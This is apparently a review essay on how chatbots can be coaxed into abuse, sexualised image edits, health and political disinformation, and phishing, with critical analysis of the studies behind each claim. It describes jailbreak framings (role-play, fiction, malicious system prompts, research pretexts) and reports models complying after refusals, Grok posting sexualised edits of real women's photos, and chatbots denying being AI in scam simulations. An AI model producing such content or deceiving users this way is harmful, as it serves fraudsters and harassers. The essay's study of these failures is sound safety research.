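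Tantucci and Culpeper use the term "AI moral dilemma" for the conflict between imitating people, which means returning insults, and safety training, which rewards restraint. They argue that in a long hostile exchange, the text of the conversation makes retaliation more likely and can override that training. They think the dilemma has no clear solution, because any system built to imitate people will also imitate their conflicts.

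### Playing a party to someone else's quarrel

In the study's experiment, nobody insulted the model itself. Its task was to write plausible lines for a stranger in a car park, and a courteous reply in the middle of a shouting match would often have been implausible. The experiment therefore does not support the opening claim of Lancaster University's press release for the study, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge".

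The same point applies to the finding about escalation, because human arguments tend to get ruder as they continue. A model that predicts them well will get ruder too, whether or not its safeguards are weakening. The researchers could have separated these explanations by showing the model a late turn without the hostile history, or by being rude to it directly for as many turns. Their literature review mentions an experiment closer to the second test, in which Quan and Chen (2025) gave ChatGPT 4.0 impolite prompts and got less engaged replies, but no clear rudeness.

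The model still showed some restraint. At certain points it prompted the user to confirm that the abusive material was for an academic project and would not hurt anyone. That reassurance may partly explain the results.

Whether a chatbot writes abuse as a character's line or in its own voice matters less to the person who receives it, and a harasser looking for something cruel to send has no reason to care. The study does show that safeguards meant to prevent abuse let a fair amount through when the request was to continue a quarrel between other people. Grok's posts also show that the distinction can disappear in a public thread, since the chatbot was itself a participant and its operator had told it to match the tone of the other posters.

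The percentages are also limited by the model's age, because they describe a system that OpenAI had replaced. ChatGPT had already reached version 5 while Tantucci and Culpeper were writing, and their publication record still listed the paper as in press in April 2026. The tension between imitation and restraint is more general, but five disputes and one model are too little evidence for the claim that it is hardly solvable. A person can write an abusive character without abusing anybody, and training could reward a model for making the same distinction.

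### Abusive images

Image generators can produce abusive pictures of real people who never used the system, a problem that seldom arises with text. In January 2024 users of 4chan and X spread sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, and one post reportedly drew more than 47 million views before its removal. Microsoft responded by changing the image model in its Designer tool.

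Grok could edit images in the same public X threads where it posted text replies. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to show them in bikinis or less clothing, and Grok posted the edited pictures where the women and their followers could see them. Some of the pictures sexualised children. X first limited image generation in these replies to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month.

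Many of these requests were straightforward and involved no trickery, so much of this episode falls outside prompt manipulation in the strict sense. The operator had released an editing tool without an effective limit on what users could do to photographs of other people.

Safeguards against such images can also fail when the user asks for nothing explicit. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, the British security company Mindgard told the BBC in June 2026 that a simple prompt could lead ChatGPT to generate sexualised and graphically violent images, and OpenAI replied that it had acted to stop this. MyJoyOnline notes that the pictures showed AI-generated adults. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.4 and reports that Mindgard found other ways round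 the restrictions after OpenAI tightened them.

A month later Mindgard found that the same jailbreak worked on SpaceXAI's Grok, so the weakness was not limited to OpenAI's safeguards. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok produced pictures of nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction. Neither the OpenAI finding nor the Grok finding includes a success rate.

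## How easily can a model be made to produce convincing false information?

Chatbots differ widely in how easily they can be made to produce false information. In one test in November 2025, two widely used chatbots refused all 90 requests for false health content, while each of four others complied with more than half. False information can be harder to screen out than abuse, because an article claiming that sunscreen causes cancer may be calm and polite throughout. To refuse such a request, a system has to detect that the claim is false and that the user wants it presented as true.

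A group of health researchers based mainly in Adelaide, Australia, has run tests of this kind since 2023. Its members include Bradley Menz, Natansh Modi and Ashley Hopkins.

### The 2023 benchmark

Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, asked five chatbots for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. In September 2023, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and HuggingChat (running Meta's Llama 2) wrote 113 posts in response to 120 plain requests. Bard wrote its 37 in 23 minutes. As requested, the posts included testimonials from invented patients and doctors, and scientific references that were mostly fabricated. ChatGPT attached a disclaimer to 37 of its 40 posts, but put it at the end, where anyone could delete it.

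Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 2 each refused every request, including 80 disguised ones. Twelve weeks later, Claude 2 still refused, but Copilot wrote the posts even when the requests were not disguised. Microsoft had not explained its safeguards publicly, so Menz and colleagues could not tell whether it had loosened them on purpose.

### Chatbots built to lie

In their next study, *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (2025), Modi, Menz and colleagues took the position of a dishonest developer. They used five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), GPT-4o (OpenAI), Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google), Grok Beta (xAI) and Llama 3.2-90B Vision (Meta). They reached each one through its API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's own software send text to the model. In a system prompt, they instructed the model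 to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone. They also asked for precise percentages, jargon and invented references attributed to leading journals, as Cyprus Mail reports.

The researchers then put ten questions to each chatbot, twice. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information* lists the questions, which an honest visitor might ask, such as whether garlic is better than antibiotics for an infection or what causes the spread of HIV. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. Four of the models gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude did so 8 times. The false answers included claims that HIV is airborne and that 5G causes infertility.

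The 88% average doesn't match the rate of any of the five models. Four had no effective protection against a malicious system prompt, and the fifth, Claude, had partial protection. Claude's rate is uncertain, because 8 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 19% to 64%, even if the repeated questions count as independent.

The figure is also weak evidence of how often an ordinary chatbot gets health questions wrong. Hopkins stressed that the results do not reflect the models' normal behaviour. In its announcement of the study, the University of South Australia (2025) nevertheless advised readers to trust their doctor and not a chatbot. The evidence better supports a narrower warning about unfamiliar health chatbots on websites. Users cannot see these chatbots' system prompts, and in this test, polished writing and journal references did not indicate that an answer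 was honest.

Modi and colleagues also looked at OpenAI's GPT Store, where the public can share customised versions of ChatGPT. They built a working disinformation chatbot with the store's tools. According to the University of South Australia, they also found public tools already there that produced health disinformation. This part of the study was exploratory and doesn't show how common such tools were.

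### Six consumer apps in November 2025

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* by Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), from the same group, again tested models as ordinary users would encounter them. From 27 to 30 November 2025, the group gave 90 prompts to each of six consumer platforms, with default settings and a new conversation for every prompt. The prompts came from the 2023 benchmark and covered six false claims: the two about sunscreen and the alkaline diet, and the claims that vaccines cause autism, hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, genetically modified foods serve to control the population, and sugar causes cancer.

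Thirty prompts asked for the false content directly. Another thirty used characterisation, which gives the model a role, such as a doctor convinced of the claim. The other thirty used fictionalisation, which presents the text as part of a story. Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation only if it stated the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer, and they agreed on every answer.

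| Platform (model) | Direct, of 30 | Characterisation, of 30 | Fictionalisation, of 30 | Total, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 (73%) |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 (67%) |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 (64%) |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 (60%) |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

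Gemini matched ChatGPT and Claude on direct requests, but it complied with 58 of the 60 indirect ones. Modi and colleagues conclude that its protection depended much more on how a request was phrased than on its substance.

Disguising a request did not always make it more effective. Grok wrote disinformation for 19 of the direct prompts but only 10 of those that gave it a role. The ranking of the four weaker platforms also depends on the mix of prompts, two-thirds of which were indirect. If direct and indirect requests counted equally, Gemini's rate would fall to 48%, the lowest of the four, and Grok's would stay at about 61%.

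Copilot and ChatGPT ran closely related OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but Copilot scored 60 and ChatGPT scored zero. In September 2023, when both ran GPT-4, Copilot refused and ChatGPT complied. A hospital therefore can't learn much about a product's safeguards from the name of its underlying model. Modi and colleagues describe Copilot's safeguards as having weakened since 2023, when it rejected all direct requests, but the earlier study had already recorded that change by December 2023.

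### What zero in ninety proves

If a chatbot fails independently on a share *p* of such requests, the chance of no failures in 90 is

(1 − *p*)^90

On these assumptions, a chatbot that fails on 1% of requests has about a 40% chance of refusing all ninety, so it could easily have passed the test. The chance drops to 5% at a failure rate of about 3.3%. Ninety refusals therefore make a higher rate unlikely, but they do not show that the rate is zero.

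The assumption that the prompts are independent is probably wrong. They covered only six topics, with an average of 15 prompts on each, and a chatbot that has learned to refuse anything about vaccines and autism will probably refuse every prompt on that subject. In the extreme case, where a chatbot either refuses all the prompts on a topic or answers them all, the test amounts to six observations. Six refusals out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% across health topics. The correct upper limit presumably lies between 3.3% and 39%, and the study can't narrow that range.

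All six claims are also well-known falsehoods. The group had published prompts from its 2023 tests, so a company could have trained its model to refuse them. All the prompts were in English, and nobody reworded a request after a refusal. The difference between the platforms still holds, since the gap between zero and 54 is far too wide to be chance. But ChatGPT and Claude showed resistance to a fixed set of old requests, and a determined user would try others.

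In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked seven models from early 2025 to write statements supporting misleading medical claims. If a model refused, they tried fictionalisation, then characterisation, and then characterisation again in a new conversation. By the end, DeepSeek-R1 had complied in 49 of 50 cases, and the most resistant system, a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Copilot, had complied in 35. Hundreds of hospitals in China use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

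Those rates allow up to four attempts, so they can't be compared with the single-attempt rates in the table. The 50 cases also covered only 14 claims, one for each medical specialty, and some of these, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart, had no clear right answer. The results on references are more informative. Yang and colleagues told the models to cite real articles and check that they were authentic, but the models still hallucinated between 39% and 73% of their references, so a person who wants fake references for a false claim may get them without asking.

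### Why an app and an API can give different results

GPT-4o gave 20 false answers out of 20 in the 2025 study, and ChatGPT gave none out of 90 in the study that followed. OpenAI may well have improved its safeguards in between, but the comparison can't isolate that effect because the studies differed in other ways. The later study tested a newer model and used the consumer app instead of the API. Its malicious instruction also came from a user rather than from the system prompt, which models generally learn to treat as more authoritative.

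In a consumer app, the company controls the system prompt and any filters, and may also choose which version of the model handles a request and set the levels of randomness and reasoning. A developer using the API writes the system prompt, can adjust some of the settings, and may face fewer filters. Safeguards in the app therefore don't stop a fraudster who has API access, and tests run through the API can miss them.

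*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the APIs and chatbot interfaces of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between March and May 2026. The researchers sent identical questions to both within seconds of each other. On average, the API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and they were more consistent when the researchers repeated a question. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

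They then tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour by adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden system prompts and changing the API's settings. This changed the results in some cases but did not reliably close the gap. Their tests covered knowledge, social bias and sycophancy, and none asked a model to write disinformation, so the 3.4 points cannot be used to correct the results of health studies.

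*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behaviour in conversations that might feed a delusion, reports nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the API as in the app. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and there was more harmful behaviour in the app.

Testers can sometimes work out whether a safeguard is in the model or in the service that offers it. In 2023, Claude 2 refused Menz and colleagues' requests on Poe, a service that offers models from several companies. They later found that Claude 2 also refused on Anthropic's own site, while Llama 2 complied on Poe, so the refusals evidently came from Claude 2 and not from Poe. They inferred that Copilot's refusals came from the service, because the same GPT-4 complied in ChatGPT.

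### When the falsehood is already in the prompt

A model can also pass on false information that it has failed to recognise. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a study that The Lancet Digital Health published in February 2026. According to The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*, an editorial on the study, they put 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, some built for general use and some specifically for medicine. (The researchers' own institution gives lower figures, nine models and more than a million prompts.)

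Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the three kinds of material: real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added to each, health myths collected from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians for the researchers. In one altered note, a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus was told to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this advice.

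The models accepted the false claim in about 32% of cases overall. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives the rate as almost 47% for discharge notes and 9% for Reddit posts. Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that a claim's style affects these models more than its accuracy does.

The comparison between hospital notes and Reddit posts can't support such a strong conclusion, because the claims differed as well as the style. The advice about cold milk is a subtle error that many people without medical training would also miss, while a myth popular on Reddit has probably been debunked many times in the model's training data. Isolating the effect of style would require putting the same false claim in both a hospital note and a Reddit post.

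In another part of the study, the researchers did hold the claim constant, presenting each one neutrally and then again with ten kinds of faulty argument. Acceptance rose when the user appealed to authority, for instance by posing as a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation, but most of the other arguments lowered it. An appeal to popularity, the suggestion that everyone believes the claim, cut acceptance to about one in eight. Perhaps models have learned to associate that kind of rhetoric with misinformation, while a doctor's endorsement is usually a good reason to believe something.

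Models are more likely to accept a falsehood written in an authoritative style, though the effect is smaller than the gap between 9% and 47% suggests. An attacker could exploit this by planting false medical advice in text that a patient's AI assistant will read. It can also cause harm by accident, if a doctor makes a mistake in a note that software then summarises.

GPT-4o was the least susceptible model, while the most susceptible accepted 63.6% of the false claims. According to The Lancet, models adapted for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* quotes the researchers' view that safety depends less on a model's size than on grounding its answers in facts and on safeguards that account for context. Size still mattered in their results. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than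 45% of the claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%.

Better recognition of falsehoods would not by itself stop models from producing them. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a 2025 preprint that used drugs with both brand and generic names, reports that models do not reliably resist requests for medical misinformation even when they have the knowledge to identify the error. Omar and colleagues measured whether a model detects false claims, while the studies by Menz and Modi measured whether it writes them on request. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

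### Political claims and the models of 2026

The health studies cover only models available up to November 2025. For newer models, the best evidence concerns politics. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in July 2026 with claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed media and accounts. Each week, its software collects about a million articles and posts, extracts claims that would do serious harm if many people believed them, and drops any that a fact-checking model labels true. The remaining claims include false, misleading and unverifiable ones.

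The researchers asked each model for content supporting a claim, framing the request in four ways. The simplest was a request for a social media post, and the most elaborate gave the model a role such as news influencer or campaigner. None of the requests included the claim's source or indicated whether it was true. Another model classified each response by whether it kept the claim, made it more harmful or toned it down. This model agreed with human judges 92.3% of the time on whether a response promoted the claim.

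As a control, the researchers also asked for posts about harmless political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. The table gives results for eight of the models.

| Model | Promoted the state-backed claim | Made the claim more harmful (included in the previous column) | Promoted a harmless political fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 0.5% | 70% |
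| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 0.7% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0.0% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7% | 17.3% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 1.5% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 15.8% | 91% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 62.2% | 96% |

Newer models were not always safer. Claude Opus 5 promoted 13.2% of the claims, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Size did not explain the differences either. The three Ministral models, small systems from the French company Mistral, complied most often and usually added harmful details of their own. One turned a claim into an accusation about weaponising deadly pathogens, which was not in the original.

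The last column shows that caution can also affect harmless posts. Claude Haiku 4.5 often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics to them, and the judge counted those posts as toned down. Quelle and colleagues attribute part of its good score to this general caution about politics. Even so, it promoted harmless facts nearly eight times as often as state-backed claims, so it clearly distinguished between them. Some of DeepSeek V4 Flash's refusals look like censorship rather than protection against disinformation, because it promoted 96% of the harmless facts but only 18% of accurate statements critical of China.

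Unlike in the health tests, the direct request worked best and the elaborate framings did worse. The most likely reason is that the health myths are old and notorious, so a model recognises a direct request for one unless the user disguises it. A model is less likely to recognise a claim that first appeared last week, particularly without web search, which the test excluded. A disguise may then only make the request look suspicious.

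ChatGPT produced no disinformation on health, but OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models complied 44.5% to 53.6% of the time on political claims. Quelle and colleagues used API access, so the difference could come from the subject, the means of access or the model. A perfect score on six health myths therefore may not extend to other falsehoods.

Two other assessments also found wide differences between models. *Beyond Spam Bots*, a 2026 report from NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, gives eight models vulnerability scores from 5.75% to 80%. The Decoder reports that in an Estonian test of resistance to Russian propaganda, Claude Fable 5 came first with 95.2 and Mistral's models finished in the bottom third. The grader was another Claude model, which could have favoured Claude models, though disinformation experts had validated it. The test also measured whether models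 spot and reject propaganda, which conflicts less with being helpful than refusing to write it does.

### Financial falsehoods

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) measures what happens when false news reaches AI agents that trade shares, so it tests how models respond to false information they receive, not how easily they produce it. Its closest historical example is from 2013, when hackers hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House and share prices briefly plunged. The false report was one short sentence that any of the hackers could have written without AI, but they needed the account because traders trusted it.

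A false statement about a company's profits may also be harder for a model to refuse than a health myth. The model has no scientific consensus to compare with a small firm's revenue last quarter, and it can't check the figure without access to the accounts. The results for recent political claims suggest that bare requests would often succeed, but this extrapolates from another subject.

### Writing a falsehood and persuading someone

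All these success rates count texts, not people who believed them. Menz and colleagues called the blog posts of 2023 "highly persuasive", but their study did not test whether reading them changed anyone's mind. When the 2025 study appeared, Modi warned of disinformation "more persuasive than anything seen before", which a count of false answers cannot establish. Quelle and colleagues are more careful and state that their benchmark measures a model's propensity to help a state campaign, not its effect on beliefs.

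*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a viewpoint article from August 2026, argues that readers take clinical language as a sign of credibility and cites the study by Omar and colleagues in support. The argument is plausible, but Omar and colleagues tested how models respond to clinical language, so their results are not direct evidence about patients. The Lancet points out that the study did not investigate health outcomes or users' trust.

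Measuring persuasion requires human participants and, ideally, a comparison with what people already see. Chen and Kalla (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, note that earlier models could shift voters' attitudes, but prior research had found them no more persuasive than standard campaign practices. They consider the question open again for models released from late 2025. Quelle and colleagues cite an experiment by Akbulut and colleagues in which models instructed to manipulate people changed their beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health.

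Persuasion is therefore a real possibility, but how often a model complies does not show how many people its texts would persuade. Meta AI's 66 texts out of 90 could have convinced many readers or none. A chatbot that grants one request in 100 may do more damage than one that grants them all, if a trusted account spreads that one text to a large audience.

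## Do chatbots write phishing messages, and do people fall for them?

Chatbots write phishing messages, often after an initial refusal, and a minority of the people who receive them click. Criminals also use chatbots in their daily work, but official fraud figures can't show how much more money they steal as a result. Testing a chatbot shows whether it will write the message, and an experiment with recipients shows whether anyone acts on it, but only information about real crimes can show whether fraudsters gain.

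### Six chatbots and a fake charity

Reuters reporters tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI to write phishing emails aimed at older Americans for *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in September 2025. The chatbots mostly refused when the intent to defraud was clear, but all six complied after mild coaxing or a simple pretext, such as research into phishing or a novel about fraud. Grok wrote an appeal from an invented charity for the elderly, warned that nobody should use it in the real world, and suggested a more urgent ending. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, refused at first on the grounds that the emails could cause real harm, but complied after a polite plea.

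After a reporter mentioned research, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI also wrote fake tax demands from the US Internal Revenue Service and fake text messages from large banks. They gave detailed advice on running a fraud from start to finish.

Chatbots sometimes gave opposite answers to similar requests. ChatGPT and Meta AI each refused to help someone claiming to be a novelist, then complied minutes later in a new session, while Claude and Gemini refused the same requests every time. But Gemini refused to help one reporter who posed as a phishing researcher and helped another who told a similar story the same day. Randomness in how the models choose tokens or small differences in wording could explain these reversals.

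Google told Reuters it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards, but would not describe them. Anthropic said phishing breaks its usage policy and that it may suspend offenders, and Meta said it keeps testing its products. OpenAI declined to comment on the results, but said its investigators look for scams and cut off the accounts behind them. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 had already listed drafting phishing emails among the tasks the model was useful for.

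The Reuters reporters collected examples but did not measure how often the chatbots complied. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) measured this for six models from the same companies. Fred Heiding, a Harvard phishing researcher, had also worked with Reuters on its investigation. He and Lermen sent each model 40 prompts through its API, ten in each of four categories: openly malicious requests, requests with a claim of authority, requests with no mention of fraud, and requests with a statement that the safeguards were switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the prompts in one or more categories.

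With ten prompts per category, seven successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. The category that did not mention fraud is also hard to interpret, because one of its prompts asked for a message in which a grandchild in distress begs for money, which a scriptwriter might also request. The Reuters reporter kept asking after a refusal, while this test recorded one response to each prompt, so GPT-5's good result here does not contradict its poor one with Reuters.

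Filters have little to detect when a fraud consists mostly of friendly conversation. In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster spends weeks becoming a victim's friend or partner before steering them to a fake investment site. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had a model write 250 conversations of this kind, up to the point where money comes in, and ran them through filters from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The filters flagged only harmless remarks. Meta's filter did catch 98% of conversations imitating tax scams, which contain threats and demands for payment.

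The researchers also told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, all from 2025 or earlier, to play a human character, then asked them in several ways whether they were AI. None of the models admitted it in any of the 300 sessions.

### Fake login pages

A phishing email often leads to a copy of a company's login page, which records whatever the victim types. In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can build such pages. They gave 14 models a total of 30,192 prompts for imitations of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and the bank Wells Fargo. The models included commercial systems, open ones and "uncensored" ones, which are open models without their makers' restrictions.

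The models answered 96.8% of the prompts, and 96.2% of the answers produced a page that a browser could display. The researchers then typed invented passwords into the pages, and the software saved them on 38.7% of the pages. Many of the others looked finished but silently failed to save anything.

The 96.8% figure is weaker evidence about safeguards than it seems, because more than 25,000 of the prompts did not contain the word "phishing", and only the uncensored models received prompts that did. A web designer may have good reason to ask for a page that resembles a well-known one, so compliance does not necessarily show that a safeguard failed. GPT-5 was the most cautious model, refusing about 19% of its prompts. When it did comply, it usually built a generic login page without the company's name, which is much less useful to a fraudster.

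GPT-4.1, an ordinary commercial model from 2025, produced working phishing pages 86% to 94% of the time, while the uncensored models, which had their restrictions removed, rarely exceeded 45%. A fraudster who uses an uncensored model to avoid refusals may therefore get worse results.

For comparison, Ji and colleagues examined 64 phishing kits, ready-made packages that criminals had used against the same four companies between 2021 and 2025, and found that 57.8% worked. The comparison is loose because the researchers checked whether the models' pages saved the stolen passwords, but for the kits they checked where the passwords would go. They had also regenerated more than 9,000 of the models' pages with improved prompts after finding faults, so a beginner's first attempts would probably have gone worse. But a fraudster can discard the failures and needs only one page that works.

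The pages did not look much like the originals. Sixty-one people rated a sample for similarity on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.02. But they saw each copy next to the real page, which a victim would not. Someone who signs in twice a year may not notice that the logo is missing. The rating therefore can't be converted into a share of people deceived.

### 108 older volunteers

Heiding and the Reuters reporters tested whether people would click links in the emails. They recruited 108 volunteers from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, who agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour. The reporters reviewed several dozen emails written by five chatbots and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Gemini's emails were left out because there were few volunteers. Each person received one to three emails, and anyone who clicked a link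 landed on a page explaining the study.

Twelve people clicked, or 11.1%. To allow for chance in a sample this small, take the observed share *p* = 12/108, the number of people *n* = 108, and *z* = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

which comes to about 6% to 18%. The true rate for similar volunteers and similar emails could lie anywhere in that range.

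The interval does not account for differences between the study and real life. Choosing the most persuasive emails probably raised the rate, although a criminal would choose them too. Heiding and Lermen suspect that other features of the study lowered it, because the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days. It is not known which effect was larger.

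Heiding and Lermen describe everyone who clicked as "compromised", which is too strong. The volunteers had not entered a password or sent money, and some would have stopped at the next page, though others might have gone on. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, clicked on an offer of discounts written by Meta AI. He didn't need a discount and could not explain why he clicked. The previous Christmas, he had given his card details to a real fraudster who claimed he owed delivery fees, and he avoided losing money only because his bank refused a $200 charge.

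Heiding and Lermen also break down the results by chatbot. The emails in this breakdown add up to 269, one more than the total they report.

| Chatbot | Emails sent | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |

The study was not designed to rank the chatbots, so these results do not establish that Meta AI is the most dangerous. It used nine emails from five chatbots, an average of fewer than two each, so a difference between chatbots may simply reflect what the emails offered, such as a free coffee or a tax refund. The reporters also chose which emails the volunteers received. The samples were very small, too. If every email had the same 4.5% chance of a click, ChatGPT's 33 emails would still have drawn none about 22% of the time.

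Reuters sets the 11% beside a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients test their own staff with simulated phishing. In 2024, 5.8% of those test emails succeeded. Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails, while the 11% is a share of people, most of whom had more than one chance to click. The comparison therefore doesn't show that emails written by AI work twice as well as ordinary ones. Per email, the volunteers' rate was 12 out of 268, or 4.5%, which is lower than Proofpoint's.

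That doesn't show that AI-written emails work less well either, because Proofpoint's figure comes from employees, who may have had training, and from emails that their employers selected. A control group would have needed volunteers from the same two organisations, chosen at random to receive phishing emails written by people. Without one, the study shows that AI-written phishing can deceive some older people, but not that it deceives more of them than phishing written by people.

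### Trials with a comparison group

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 112 people received different kinds of phishing emails. Between 30% and 44% clicked on those written by GPT-4, compared with 19% to 28% for ordinary phishing emails and 69% to 79% for emails people had designed using an established method of persuasion.

A year later the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, studied spear phishing, in which the sender tailors the message to the recipient. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. For two of the groups, software built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the web for information about each person and wrote an email based on what it found.

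In the control group, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for both the emails by human experts and the fully automated ones, and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates.

With about 25 people in a group, a rate of 54% has a confidence interval of roughly 35% to 72%, so the experts may have been much better or worse than the software. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the software wrote a separate one for each person, using a field of study and a university that the participants had supplied. The control group's 12% comes from a single email adapted from spam, and a better one would have narrowed the gap.

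Researching and writing one personal email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the software needed no human time and cost about four cents. Heiding and colleagues used an economic model to calculate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when attackers target large numbers of people. They did not use data on criminals' actual profits.

The larger trials found much lower rates. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) covered about 9,000 employees of a university and found AI-written messages at least as effective as human ones when they appeared to come from inside the organisation. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,741 employees of a German university. Given only an email address, the researchers' software searched the web, wrote a profile of the person and composed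 an email. It used open models running on their own computers. A cautious criminal might do the same, because no AI company can then see the requests.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personal, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| General, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| General, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

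(The researchers give 10.0% in the first row, which is the share of emails sent instead of delivered.)

Using AI to write general phishing emails made no clear difference to how many people clicked. Personalised emails got more clicks, and Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI-written spear phishing almost triples the click rate. This overstates the effect of personalisation, because their software could write personalised emails only to people who had information about them online, whereas most of the general emails went to people who had none. The two groups might differ in other ways, such as how often they read their email.

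The researchers guarded against this by sending general emails to 600 people who did have information online. Averaged over three subgroups, about 6.8% clicked on the AI's general email and 4.9% on the human-written one. Compared with those rates, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2. The estimate is rough because only about 100 people in each subgroup received each email.

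The person in the second row, a senior security researcher, did more than twice as well as the AI using the same sources. This seems to conflict with the tie in 2024, but this time the human side wrote to each target individually. The AI side was probably weaker, since the team chose open models that were cheap to run instead of the best commercial ones. A frontier model from late 2026 might well do better than either.

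Criminals may not care much about the software's lower click rate, because its emails cost only three cents each, or about 30 cents per click, and it could write to everyone. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes per click. The university warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have reduced clicks, but it also let the emails bypass its spam filter, which must have increased them.

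### A week of friendly messages

A chatbot can keep talking to its target after the first message. Gressel and colleagues asked 22 people to exchange messages with two partners every day for a week, supposedly for a study of how relationships form online. One partner was a person with six hours' training in scammers' methods. Participants learned only afterwards that the other was software, based mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI.

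On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) installed it for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also reported more trust in the AI, particularly emotional trust, and sent it at least 70% of their messages. Some had suspected the truth during the week, but accepted the software's excuses.

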